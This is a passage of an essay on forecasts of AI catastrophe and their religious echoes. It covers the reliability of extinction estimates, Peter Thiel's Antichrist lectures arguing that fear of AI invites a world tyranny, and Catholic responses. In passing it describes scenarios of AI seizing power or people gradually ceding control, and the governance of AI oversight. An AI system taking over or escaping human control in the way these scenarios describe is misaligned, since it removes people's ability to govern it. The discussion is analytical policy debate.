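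The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain this spread in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, deduction from an accepted theory, or personal judgment. Insurers have past cases because many similar drivers have had accidents, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. Forecasts of extinction through AI rest on judgment because there are no past cases and no accepted theory. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to people having such estimates, only to using them for public policy. Their argument also applies to a confident low number, so a government still has to decide what to do without a reliable probability.

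A probability estimate can also be dogmatic. No evidence can change an estimate of exactly 0%, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero, and an estimate of exactly 100% is equally fixed. Andreessen asked what would change the doomers' minds, but his own estimate of 0% implies that nothing could change his. The top of Yudkowsky's range, 100%, has the same problem.

Expert opinion deserves some discount too. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped run the tournament, as finding that specialists tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts lose accuracy quickly as they reach further ahead. But generalists have also made large errors on AI. The tournament's superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils,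 by 2025, and the experts gave about 9%. Two companies' systems did it in July 2025. Doing better on such questions does not make somebody right about extinction, and the institute found no clear link between participants' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about the long term.

The community's record of revising its beliefs is harder to judge. In about 2000, Yudkowsky's institute hoped to build a superhuman AI itself and thought this would probably happen around 2008 or 2010. He later decided that building one was extremely dangerous and became the best-known opponent of doing so. He changed his mind about the most important question, which prophets seldom do, but he had also been far off about the date.

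Forecasters are also making a larger revision to their scenarios. Older scenarios describe an AI that seizes power abruptly. In newer ones, which Jedlička reviews, people hand over work, culture and government to AI bit by bit until they no longer control any of them. This could be an honest response to the way AI has actually spread, through many companies over several years. It could also resemble what prophecy teachers did when the Common Market gained too many members to fit their predictions. The test is whether forecasters have lowered their probability for the abrupt scenario, and whether the gradual one rules anything out. Jedlička finds the gradual scenario too smooth because it leaves out the strikes, political movements and revolts by which people have resisted new machines before.

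*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that if the AI boom collapses, people in the AI-risk community may interpret events so that they were still right. They might say, for instance, that AI was on course all along and safety campaigners slowed it down. This would be like someone who had predicted the date of the apocalypse explaining that the faithful prayed it away. Forecasters can avoid this only by writing down beforehand what a slowdown would mean.

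Some AI-risk warnings make predictions that can be checked. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI progress almost month by month, with an AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027. It has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control. Readers can check its early chapters against the news, although being right about programming would not prove that either ending will happen. Other warnings are much less specific. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but did not predict a disaster if companies refused. They did not pause, and the models that followed caused no catastrophe. That did not make the letter wrong, but people who heard it as an alarm had some reason to take the next warning less seriously.

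Warnings can also change what happens. Jedlička compares AI to a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. If enough people expect machines to take over, their panic, resistance or haste to build them first could cause a crisis before any such machines exist. But a warning that governments act on may prevent the disaster and look foolish afterwards. If there has been no catastrophe by 2050, observers will therefore not know straight away whether the warnings were mistaken or useful.

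### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Gebru, Torres, Thelot and Belsunces Gonçalves make the practical objection that people neglect the harm AI does now while they discuss the end of the world. Thelot mentions face recognition that misidentifies Black people and hiring software that screens out disabled applicants. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, made a similar point in London in November 2023, during the British government's AI safety summit. She asked whether it was not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm threw him off his health plan.

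In a study published in the journal *PNAS* in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested how AI-risk warnings affect the public. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about its present effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. All then answered questions about how much various risks worried them.

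Headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Participants were also much more concerned about present harms than about extinction to begin with. If the three experiments were equal in size and divided people evenly among three or four groups, each group had 900 to 1,200 members. That is enough to measure a difference in average worry to within about a tenth of a standard deviation, so a large drop in worry about present harms would almost certainly have shown up, but a very small one might not have.

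Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that worry is a fixed quantity and that people who fear extinction have less left for discrimination. But the experiments measured worry right after participants had read some headlines, and years of exposure could have a different effect. They also leave open a version of the complaint about institutions. Parliamentary committees hold a limited number of hearings, foundations have limited budgets, and newspapers have limited front-page space. If warnings of extinction take up more of these, people harmed by AI today could lose out even if the public worries about them as much as before. To detect that, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and laws, because a survey of readers would miss it.

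## Peter Thiel's argument that fear of AI will bring the Antichrist, 2024–2026

Critics such as Marc Andreessen and Émile Torres compare AI-risk warnings with religion to discredit them. The investor Peter Thiel makes a religious argument of his own, and he means it literally. He thinks a tyrant could use fear of a catastrophe, including one caused by AI, to win consent for a world government that nobody could escape, and he calls that tyrant the Antichrist.

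Thiel co-founded the payment company PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and spy agencies. He was the first outside investor in Facebook, an early supporter of Donald Trump and a major backer of the vice-president, JD Vance. He is a Protestant. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he told an audience in San Francisco that he was "a small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal".

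Thiel's interviews and a July 2026 essay are public, but his lectures on the Antichrist were private, so outsiders know them mainly from leaked recordings and attendees' accounts. The Nerd Reich, a newsletter hostile to Thiel, reports in *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* that its author obtained transcripts of the San Francisco series and checked them against audio. Reuters, The Guardian and The Washington Post confirmed transcripts of their own. The evidence for some of the other lectures is thinner, sometimes only one listener's notes.

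### The argument step by step

Thiel gave his fullest public account in an interview with Peter Robinson for the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford University, recorded on 8 October 2024. They began with a "plot hole" in Solovyov's and Benson's stories, where the Antichrist takes over the world mostly by making hypnotic speeches. Thiel thought the atomic bomb had supplied the missing explanation of how the Antichrist could take over. His argument has seven steps.

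1. Since 1945 people have had weapons that could destroy the world, and other technologies, including AI, may prove as dangerous.
2. People fear this, and they can say so without embarrassment, because the danger is in the newspapers.
3. Hardly anyone would choose a world state that watches everybody, but people will accept one if they are "scared enough".
4. If the Antichrist came to power, it would therefore be "by talking about Armageddon all the time". His slogan would be "peace and safety".
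5. To keep that promise, his government would have to stop dangerous research everywhere. In the case of AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
6. Such a state would have "no outside left", so nobody could check its power or move away. Thiel identifies this state with the Antichrist, whom he is willing to think of as a person, an ideology or a system.
7. People worry about Armageddon but not about a world state, because they see the world state as the cure. They should worry about both, but "way more" about the Antichrist.

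Thiel concludes that people should usually go ahead with dangerous technologies, because a society without growth would be even more dangerous. He argues that such a society would be "zero sum", everyone would be nastier, and politics would become more totalitarian.

The plot hole Thiel sees in Benson's novel is smaller than he suggests. Benson's Antichrist becomes president of Europe because he prevents a war that Europeans dread, so fear already explains much of his rise. Thiel adds a fear that outlasts the crisis. The threat of an invasion passes, but the knowledge of how to build a bomb remains, so a ruler who protects people from dangerous knowledge always has a reason to stay in power.

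Robinson played a clip from *One World or None*, a 1946 film that shared its title with a book by the atomic scientists. Thiel said that "one world or none" and "Antichrist or Armageddon" are the same choice. He argued that the secular wording pushes people towards a world state, since nobody wants no world at all, while the religious wording makes it plain that both options are bad and that people should look for a third. His own third option is vague. He wants trade and contact between countries to continue, but with sceptics of free trade negotiating the treaties. He also doubts that a world state would prevent catastrophe. He pointed out that in the Bible the Antichrist comes first and Armageddon follows anyway. In a modern version, people might get a world government and "the AI still goes mad".

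### Girard's crowd and Schmitt's restrainer

René Girard, a French literary scholar who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there, held that people learn what to want by copying one another. They often end up wanting the same thing and become rivals, and the rivalry spreads until the community is close to tearing itself apart. Then the crowd blames one person, kills or expels them, and feels at peace. Girard thought that ancient myths told this story from the crowd's point of view, and that the Gospels exposed it by showing that the victim was innocent. Once people understand this, a scapegoat no longer brings them peace, and they need some other way to contain their rivalries.

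Thiel's distrust of a world state comes partly from this theory. He told Robinson that such a state would be "the biggest crowd", and that crowds in the Bible are mad rather than wise. His insistence on growth also fits the theory, because people who want the same things are less likely to fight if there is more to go round. Girard also wrote that the Antichrist boasts of bringing the peace and tolerance that Christianity promised but failed to deliver. Thiel accordingly expects the Antichrist to look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, or even "an effective altruist".

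Elsewhere in the interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, Robinson quoted Girard's 2009 remark that the more probable the apocalypse becomes, the less people talk about it. Thiel accepted the comparison with his own work, although his argument depends on people constantly talking about Armageddon. He can reconcile his argument with Girard's remark only by saying that the Antichrist is the part of the apocalypse people neglect.

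Thiel takes the political use of the *katechon*, Paul's unnamed restrainer, from Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Schmitt thought that politics depends on a distinction between friends and enemies, so a state that included all of humanity would end politics. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), he argued that medieval Christians saw their empire as the restrainer, which gave them a reason to act in history instead of waiting for it to end. The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* reports that Thiel quotes Schmitt extensively and with approval.

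Thiel's restrainer is the United States. He points to its opposition to communism in the Cold War, the world oil trade in dollars, and its old idea of itself as a Christian "City on a hill". But he also thinks a power too weak to become the Antichrist would probably make a poor restrainer. A country strong enough to stop others from ruling the world might be tempted to rule it. America is therefore the natural candidate for both roles, "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it.

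On Thiel's view, one empire can be both the restrainer and the Beast. This deals with the old difficulty that Rome is traditionally the restrainer but is also usually read as the Beast. However, he offers no clear test for when a restrainer has become an Antichrist. An American president who forced other countries to obey American rules on AI could be acting as either.

### From Stanford to Nashville

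In 2025 Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that the default political answer to existential risk is "one-world governance". He emphasized stagnation more than before, saying that technology outside computing has advanced slowly for about fifty years because the whole world has submitted to "peace and safetyism".

That autumn he gave four lectures in San Francisco, on Mondays from 15 September to 6 October, for the ACTS 17 Collective, a non-profit that promotes Christianity among technology workers. Tickets for the series cost $200 and sold out within hours. Protesters in demon masks played death metal outside the first lecture, according to The San Francisco Standard's *What the hell happened at Peter Thiel's Antichrist talk?* (2025).

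His most quoted remarks come from these lectures. He said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and, according to The Week's *Religion*, citing The Washington Post, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". He meant the Swedish climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the second lecture he called them and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist".

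RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* (2026) quotes Thiel as calling Thunberg "maybe sort of a type or a shadow" of the Antichrist, which stops short of saying she was the Antichrist. Christian writers have long used "type" for an earlier figure who is a partial model of someone still to come, and Thiel had used the word of Nero and Napoleon in the Hoover interview. He ruled out Andreessen because the Antichrist has to be popular. Girard's theory still gives a reason for unease about this part of the lectures, because a famous speaker who tells an anxious audience that a 22-year-old campaigner stands for what threatens them is doing something close to choosing a scapegoat.

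In his third lecture, on money, Thiel described tax treaties, sanctions and financial surveillance as parts of an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that an American citizen can no longer escape taxation anywhere in the world. He connected this with the mark in Revelation without which nobody can buy or sell. His examples included SWIFT, the payment-message network based near Brussels, roughly where prophecy teachers of the 1970s placed their imaginary computer.

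Thiel took the lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. International Business Times' *Peter Thiel Warns of Coming Antichrist in Rome Lectures* (2026) dates the Rome lectures to 15–18 March, while Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel's antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* (2026) gives 16–18 March. The earlier start is more likely, because Open's *Peter Thiel* (2026), an Italian report published on the 16th, describes a first lecture the previous afternoon in a 165-seat hall at the Palazzo Taverna. The audience included seminarians and a few American priests. Thiel told them that the world was in a second Cold War, between America and China, that the contest over AI would decide, and that they would learn in the last lecture who the Antichrist was. Bove's *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (2026) reports that Italian politicians called his ideas "scandalous".

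In July he published "The Pope and the Antichrist" in the conservative religious magazine First Things, with Sam Wolfe, a researcher at his investment firm. According to Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Benedict XVI's Longtime Friend of Being the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel considers whether Pope Benedict XVI secretly believed that his successor, Francis, was the Antichrist. He calls the idea "tempting" but argues that Benedict instead suspected Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who spent decades promoting a shared ethic among the world's religions and died in 2021. Much of his evidence consists of things Benedict declined to say. The newsletter objects that a method that counts silence as confirmation cannot fail. It adds that Benedict met Küng for four hours in 2005 and praised his work on the shared ethic.

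The Nashville lectures took place in the city's Masonic temple on 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October 2026. Politico obtained recordings of the first two, which Tuddenham (2026) summarises for Fortune in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Thiel said that Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV were both using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He said Obama "knows the Democrats have no ideas, but they can at least oppose AI". He claimed that the pope, whose first encyclical, in May, had been about AI, needed a distraction from the sexual abuse of children by clergy. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI.

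The dates weaken the accusation against the pope. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* points out that Leo named AI as a reason for his choice of papal name on 10 May 2025, two days after his election. He may have had several motives, but he raised the subject at the very start of his papacy. The charge about popularity is also awkward for Thiel's theory. Thiel thinks the Antichrist will gain power through popular fears, so a politician who follows public opinion on AI shows how fear spreads, but so would a politician who won votes by warning about a world government.

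The only detailed accounts of the third night come from people who were there. *Peter Thiel is a ROME Guy, No Surprise* (VisuNews, 2026) reports that Thiel described a public that trusted science until the atomic bomb, then became afraid and left managers to contain the fear by slowing science down. He placed Yudkowsky last in this history. He also waved a handful of cash at the audience, asked who wanted it, and gave it to a volunteer, to illustrate the freedom to pay anyone for any reason, which he said the Antichrist would abolish. The reporter thought the lecture had many references but little argument. Pirate Wires published a friendlier and much longer account. *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel's Rivalry With the Antichrist* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) notes that the chief marketing officer of Thiel's venture capital firm founded that website.

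On the last night, Thiel told his listeners to stop leaving finance, technology and politics to people in other cities, and to "fight", according to a tape described in Letters from Leo's *The Global Capital of Protestantism*.

### Does fear lead to a world state?

Nuclear war could clearly kill a large part of humanity, but Thiel's view of AI is harder to fit into his argument. He has to treat AI as important when he weighs the harm of regulation and as fairly ordinary when he weighs the risk. He told Douthat that AI was more than "a nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, perhaps comparable to the internet in the late 1990s, and that it might not end the stagnation. In Nashville, according to Talking Points Memo, he still thought AI would not be enough to end it, and wanted people to transform their own bodies and go to Mars. If AI is like the early internet, it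 is unlikely to kill everyone, but slowing it for a few years would also do little harm. If it is powerful enough to end half a century of stagnation, it is probably powerful enough to be dangerous.

The claim that frightened people accept more government has good support. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government gained powers over banking records that it still has. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in emergencies and never fully shrink back to their earlier size, and the magazine *Reason* has noted how close Thiel comes to this view. But Thiel's argument requires the much stronger claim that fear will merge nearly two hundred governments into one.

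Shared fear has never produced a world government. Even the fear that followed Hiroshima led to an arms race. In 2020 nearly every government feared the same virus, and they closed their borders and competed for masks and vaccines. A common danger seems to strengthen national governments more than it unites them. Thiel could answer that one success would be enough, since a world state might never end, and that AI could frighten people more than anything before it. Those are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they don't make it likely.

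Thiel's best evidence that national rules can become world rules is the American Food and Drug Administration. He told Douthat that other countries follow its decisions on medicines and follow America's nuclear regulator on reactors, so nobody could design a small modular reactor and just build it in Argentina. Many countries do copy American approvals because testing is expensive, but they can stop whenever they like. Russia approved its own Covid-19 vaccine in August 2020 without waiting for the Americans or running large trials first. Argentina is a poor example, because it began building a small reactor of its own design in 2014 under its own regulator. Shortages of money have repeatedly stopped the work.

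Most proposals for regulating AI are national. A country can require companies to test their models before release without the consent of other countries. Thiel has a stronger case against the worldwide halt to AI development that Yudkowsky wants. Yudkowsky does want enforcement across borders, and wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Even this would be a treaty between states rather than a single state, and the agreement to phase out the gases that destroy ozone shows that such treaties can work. Nearly every government joined it, and they all remained separate states. But those gases had affordable substitutes and no military use, so a similar treaty on AI would need far more intrusive inspection.

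How intrusive oversight of AI would need to be depends on the technology. At present, companies train the most capable AI systems on huge numbers of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town, and inspectors could monitor those buildings without reading anybody's keystrokes. If someone could train a dangerous system on a home computer, only something like Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" could prevent it, and Thiel's fear would be much more reasonable. A government that wants to avoid having to choose between such surveillance and the danger has some reason to act while inspections can still be narrow.

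### Would the Antichrist stop science?

Some of Thiel's critics on the right doubt that the Antichrist would be a Luddite. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a tyrant who had gained the world through technology would fear the next invention, when it would probably make him stronger. Older stories support this objection. Benson's Antichrist destroys Rome with a fleet of aircraft, Solovyov's keeps a magician at court, and Revelation describes an image that speaks.

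Bryan Caplan's theory of totalitarianism gives Thiel a better answer than he seems to have offered. A world government with no rivals can stagnate without falling behind, and a new weapon or means of communication in the wrong hands might bring it down. Its ruler would probably keep the research that helps him control people and stop the rest. On this account, the tyrant imposes stagnation after he has won, so people who want to slow one technology now are not necessarily preparing the way for him.

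Thiel thinks stagnation helps bring about tyranny. The Great Depression, which helped the Nazis take power, supports his view. But Japan has remained a peaceful democracy even though its economy has grown very slowly since the early 1990s. Average world income has also roughly doubled since the mid-1970s, so growth slowed but did not stop during the fifty years that Thiel describes as stagnant.

The people Thiel names fit his description badly, because none of them wants to stop all science. Bostrom thinks a permanent end to technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology because he expects it to kill everyone, and he has long hoped that other technologies will extend human life. Thunberg campaigns for faster cuts in carbon emissions.

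People do worry about a world tyranny. Bostrom, Caplan and Toby Ord have all written about it, and American Christians have bought tens of millions of novels about a world dictator. Even if the danger were neglected, that would be a reason to do more about it, but it wouldn't show how large the danger is.

### Two roads to one ruler

A race to build AI could also end with one ruler, if a country or company gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would not need to talk about Armageddon or promise anyone safety. When an audience member asked Thiel about AI and centralisation, he replied that if AI were the only technology that mattered, a small number of players would probably control it. He found that future uncomfortable, but he doubted that AI matters so much.

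Thiel also wants America to hold its own against China, but a clear American victory in the AI race would leave America, his restrainer, with no equal, which on his own theory is when it would be most likely to become the Antichrist. *Peter Thiel's katechon theology* (Mulgrave, 2026), a sympathetic article in a Catholic newspaper, connects him with balance-of-power politics. That suggests a more consistent aim, in which several powers keep pace and none wins. But a close race gives every competitor a reason to cut corners on safety.

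The earlier inequality helps show what Thiel would have to believe. It requires the cut in risk (*R* − *r*) to exceed the added chance of lock-in (*L*) times the share of the future's value that lock-in would destroy (*S*). Thiel regards a world tyranny as about the worst possible outcome, so 0.9 is a fair value for *S*. The other numbers below are invented.

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe, without and with it | Gain | Added chance of lock-in that would cancel the gain |
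|---|---|---|---|
| A world authority that works | 10% and 2% | 8 points | 8.9 points |
| A world authority that mostly fails, as Thiel expects | 10% and 8% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| Inspections by states that stay independent | 10% and 6% | 4 points | 4.4 points |
| The same inspections, if AI is little more dangerous than the internet | 0.5% and 0.3% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

Thiel's case against a world authority is reasonable on these figures. He expects it to fail at its main task, so it would do more harm than good if it added only about 2 percentage points to the chance of permanent tyranny. Caplan's guess at that chance for a united world was 25%. The case against ordinary regulation is much weaker, unless AI is nearly harmless. Inspections that leave two hundred governments in place would do more harm than good only if they added more than 4 points to the chance of a permanent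 world tyranny, and Thiel has not explained how they could.

Thiel would want to include the harm from stagnation. If the inspections in the third row add 1 point to the chance of lock-in, that lowers the expected value by 0.9 points and leaves a net gain of 3.1. Slower growth would have to destroy more than 3.1% of the future's expected value to reverse the result. A delay of a few years destroys only a tiny part of a future that could last many thousands of years, so the loss would have to come from wars or tyrannies caused by stagnation. Thiel believes stagnation leads to these, but he would need to show that regulating one industry makes them more likely by several percentage points.

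Inspections may also reduce the overall chance of lock-in. If an unregulated race had a 6% chance of ending in one permanent ruler, and inspections cut this to 4% but added a 1% chance of gradually leading to world government, the total chance of lock-in would fall from 6% to 5%. Someone who feared the Antichrist more than Armageddon would then have two reasons to support inspections.

### Palantir and the Antichrist's tools

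Douthat put the most personal objection directly to Thiel, asking whether it would be ironic if a man who worried publicly about the Antichrist accidentally hastened his arrival. In the exchange, which The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reprints, he noted that Thiel invests in AI, military technology and surveillance, including Palantir. He suggested that an Antichrist who imposed order on a frightened world might halt further progress but happily keep what Palantir had already made.

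Thiel replied that there were different scenarios and said, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing". This addressed his intentions, although Douthat had asked about an accident. Douthat said that he didn't think so either, and that he wanted to know how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule. Thiel then returned to the fifty years of peace and safetyism. Some of Thiel's admirers have the same doubt. One man, who said he had built his career on the principles in Thiel's book *Zero to One*, told The San Francisco Standard that Palantir's battlefield technology seemed "exactly like the Antichrist" of the lectures.

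Thiel could say that Palantir equips the restrainer. The company works for America and its allies, which compete with China and are not a world state, and governments that can find terrorists may feel less need for emergency powers. This defence holds only while those governments remain answerable to courts and voters, and by Thiel's own account the restrainer is the power most likely to go over to the Antichrist. Any government can use software that combines many kinds of records about a person, and a future world state would need a great deal of it.

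A second charge is that the theology serves his business interests. Fortune (2026) observed that his Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Thiel has also listed tax treaties among the marks of an Antichrist-like system, and International Business Times reports that in January 2026 he gave $3 million to groups opposing a proposed tax on California's billionaires. But it also reports that one of his funds sold its shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in the third quarter of 2025, which suggests he isn't only trying to raise the price of AI stocks.

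Thiel's interests affect how much weight to give his judgment where he offers little other support, though they don't make his argument false, just as Andreessen's theory about bootleggers doesn't make the warnings of extinction false. The most important steps in the argument, how likely a world state is and how much worse than AI it would be, rest almost wholly on his judgment. The religious language also carries risks. The historian Matthew Sutton, quoted in The Week, warns that once people regard their opponents as agents of Satan, they see compromise as "complicity". A listener who took Thiel at his word could harm Yudkowsky or Thunberg.

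### Sympathetic readers and effective altruists

In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel, reads the lectures as a set of models. Lonsdale is Jewish, and his reading does not depend on a literal beast from the sea. He thinks people facing a new kind of danger have to start from some concept, even a crude one, and improve it as they go. He is most unsettled by the idea that a defender of freedom can turn into what it was defending against, as empires have done before. He warns that a regime built to save people from AI could likewise become a tyranny. Lonsdale also argues that Thiel deserves a hearing because he backed Facebook and Trump early. That may be so, but nobody can yet check a forecast about the last world empire, while Facebook's success was clear within a few years.

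Lonsdale's reading works better than a literal one because it lets a secular person examine the claim, but it also removes most of the urgency. If the Antichrist is only a model of permanent tyranny, Daniel and Paul provide no evidence that such a tyranny is coming, and Thiel's case depends on his political and economic arguments.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, finds the lectures "surprisingly libertarian". It stresses that Thiel also fears a union of church and state. He criticises Catholic thinkers such as the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who want government to enforce Christian duties, and he hoped for more quarrels between Vance and the pope. He refuses to give a programme for resisting the Antichrist and tells his listeners to decide for themselves. But Reason also reports that Thiel dismissed "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the CIA of the 1960s to 1980s as a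 rogue agency that could do "some pretty bad stuff" because the communists were so much worse. Thiel warns against letting fear of one great evil excuse another, yet he accepts this reasoning when the restrainer is the one using fear.

Effective altruists, whom Thiel says the Antichrist might resemble, have mostly replied that he argues from their politics and seldom disputes a particular step in the case for AI risk. Many of them share his fear of a permanent tyranny, and some have studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. They also question his use of Paul's verse about "peace and safety", since the parallel in Jeremiah concerns false prophets who assured everyone that no invasion was coming. The people in Paul's verse are complacent, so in the dispute over AI they correspond more closely to those who say the technology is safe than to those who say it could kill everyone.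 Thiel's other proof text, from Matthew 24, supports him somewhat better, because Jesus warns there of false Christs and, in the next verse, tells his followers not to be alarmed by rumours of war.

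## Catholic, Orthodox, Muslim and East Asian responses, 2019–2026

Thiel is a Protestant, as are most of the teachers who find AI in Revelation. When he took his lectures on the Antichrist to Rome in March 2026, the Catholic Church already had an official teaching on the subject. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992) teaches that a great deception will come before Christ returns, a false messianism in which people glorify themselves in God's place. This deception begins whenever somebody claims to fulfil the messianic hope within history, especially through politics. A Catholic can apply this teaching to a world government, a paradise run by machines, or a nation with a divine mission without naming anyone as the Antichrist.

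### Benanti's charge of heresy

Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches moral theology in Rome and advises the Vatican on AI, responded to Thiel in an essay, "American heresy: should Peter Thiel be burned at the stake?", published in the French journal *Le Grand Continent* on 14 March. He wrote that everything Thiel does can be read as "a prolonged act of heresy against the liberal consensus", in the English version given by The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*. The Russian outlet RTVI's *«Сжечь на костре»*, which relays a Reuters report, keeps the full phrase. Dagens' *Prolonged act of heresy* drops the last four words and applies the rest to Thiel's lectures, which had not begun when Benanti wrote.

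The omission changes the charge. Heresy against the liberal consensus means rejecting what most democracies take for granted, such as elections and a state that answers to its citizens. In Catholic law, heresy is a baptised person's obstinate denial of a truth that Catholics must believe, and a friar cannot convict anyone of it by writing a magazine article. In his July essay for First Things, excerpted in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel complained that a priest had wondered whether to burn him, but acknowledged that the alleged heresy was "political".

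The title also puzzled readers. In *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026), a Lutheran blogger at Patheos could not tell whether it was a joke. Termites' *Must We Burn Peter Thiel?* (2026), an anonymous essay written with the help of an AI model, offers a likely explanation. The French wording echoes Simone de Beauvoir's *Must We Burn Sade?*, which examined a scandalous author seriously without calling for his work to be burned.

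Benanti starts from Girard's theory of imitation and rivalry. Thiel concluded from it that competition between companies is this same rivalry, and that a company should seek a monopoly instead. Benanti thinks Thiel carried the idea into politics. He points to *The Sovereign Individual* (1997), by James Dale Davidson and William Rees-Mogg, for which Thiel later wrote a preface. The book predicts that digital money will let a rich elite escape the nation state and make democracy obsolete. Palantir, meanwhile, sells states the means to find threats before violence breaks out. In Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic?*, the Vatican journalist Sandro Magister summarises Benanti's conclusion that institutions accepting Thiel's technology also accept his diagnosis of society as a mass of imitators who cannot govern themselves.

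Benanti's conclusion is doubtful. Britain's National Health Service uses Palantir's software, and its managers can want tidier records without holding any theory of imitation. Benanti would need to show that institutions treat citizens differently after buying the software.

Benanti also has a theological objection. Christians expect history to end once, when Christ returns and redeems it. In Benanti's reading, Thiel's apocalypse only closes one round of a cycle in which rivalry leads to violence, violence to a new order, and the new order back to rivalry. The dispute was therefore also religious, although the famous phrase was about politics. Benanti is less convincing when he says Thiel believes that only a despotic world government can save people, because Thiel identifies such a government with the Antichrist. Benanti's reading has to rest on what Palantir does, despite what Thiel says.

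Other Catholics objected to the topic itself. James Martin, an American Jesuit, told The Advocate that people should ignore speculation about the Antichrist, since Jesus said even he did not know when the end would come (*'Agent of chaos' Peter Thiel is lecturing on the Antichrist*). The Jesuit Antonio Spadaro said the pope worries about rhetoric that enlists God in an army and turns war into a metaphysical battle of good against evil (interview in Gressani 2026). In July the church historian Massimo Faggioli warned European elites about authoritarian technocrats who present themselves as theologians (Kathpress, *USA-Experte warnt Europa vor neuer Technokraten-Theologie*). All three spoke for themselves, and the Vatican has issued no judgment on Thiel's theology.

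### "Magnifica Humanitas"

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026. An encyclical is a letter to the whole church and one of the most authoritative documents a pope writes. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial workers. The earlier letter defended private property but also fair wages, workers' associations and the state's duty to protect the poor. By choosing that date, Leo XIV presented AI, like the factory, as a question about work and who has power over whom.

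The encyclical has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse (2026), which quotes from its opening. Leo writes that God gave people their humanity and revealed it fully in Christ, and that no machine can replace it. He fears "new forms of dehumanisation" that overshadow human dignity. He says progress comes from people who listen to one another and look for what unites them. He describes a decisive choice in which one option is to build a new Tower of Babel. Ta Nea's *Η Αποκάλυψη του Ιωάννη και η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises the letter as saying that AI must remain in people's service and not become a mechanism for dominating them.

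Moravec and Kurzweil saw forgetting and death as defects for engineers to fix. Leo XIV (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of the person. Late in *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, he asks people to accept human limitations as "a natural and positive reality". This does not mean he objects to medicine. Christians also hope to overcome death, but they expect resurrection as a gift from God, so they have less reason to treat the body as a failed design.

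In the same passage, Leo commends the "wise architect", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, who builds for the common good out of hope for the Kingdom of God. Christians expect the Kingdom to be completed when Christ returns, and Leo uses it as a reason to do patient work now. Babel comes from a Genesis story about human pride at the beginning of history. Ta Nea contrasts the encyclical's treatment of the end of the world with that of Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, who has made AI part of a story about the last days.

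An earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), came much closer to the prophecy teachers. Two Vatican departments issued this note on artificial and human intelligence in January of that year, under Pope Francis. It warns against idolatry and says AI may be more seductive than the old idols, which had mouths but could not speak. AI can speak, or seems to, and here the note cites Revelation 13:15, the verse about the speaking image. But it makes no prediction from the verse. It says that people who worshipped such a machine would really be worshipping humanity, which would become a slave to its own work. This is an idealist reading of Revelation, which treats it as describing a pattern that can recur whether or not the end is near.

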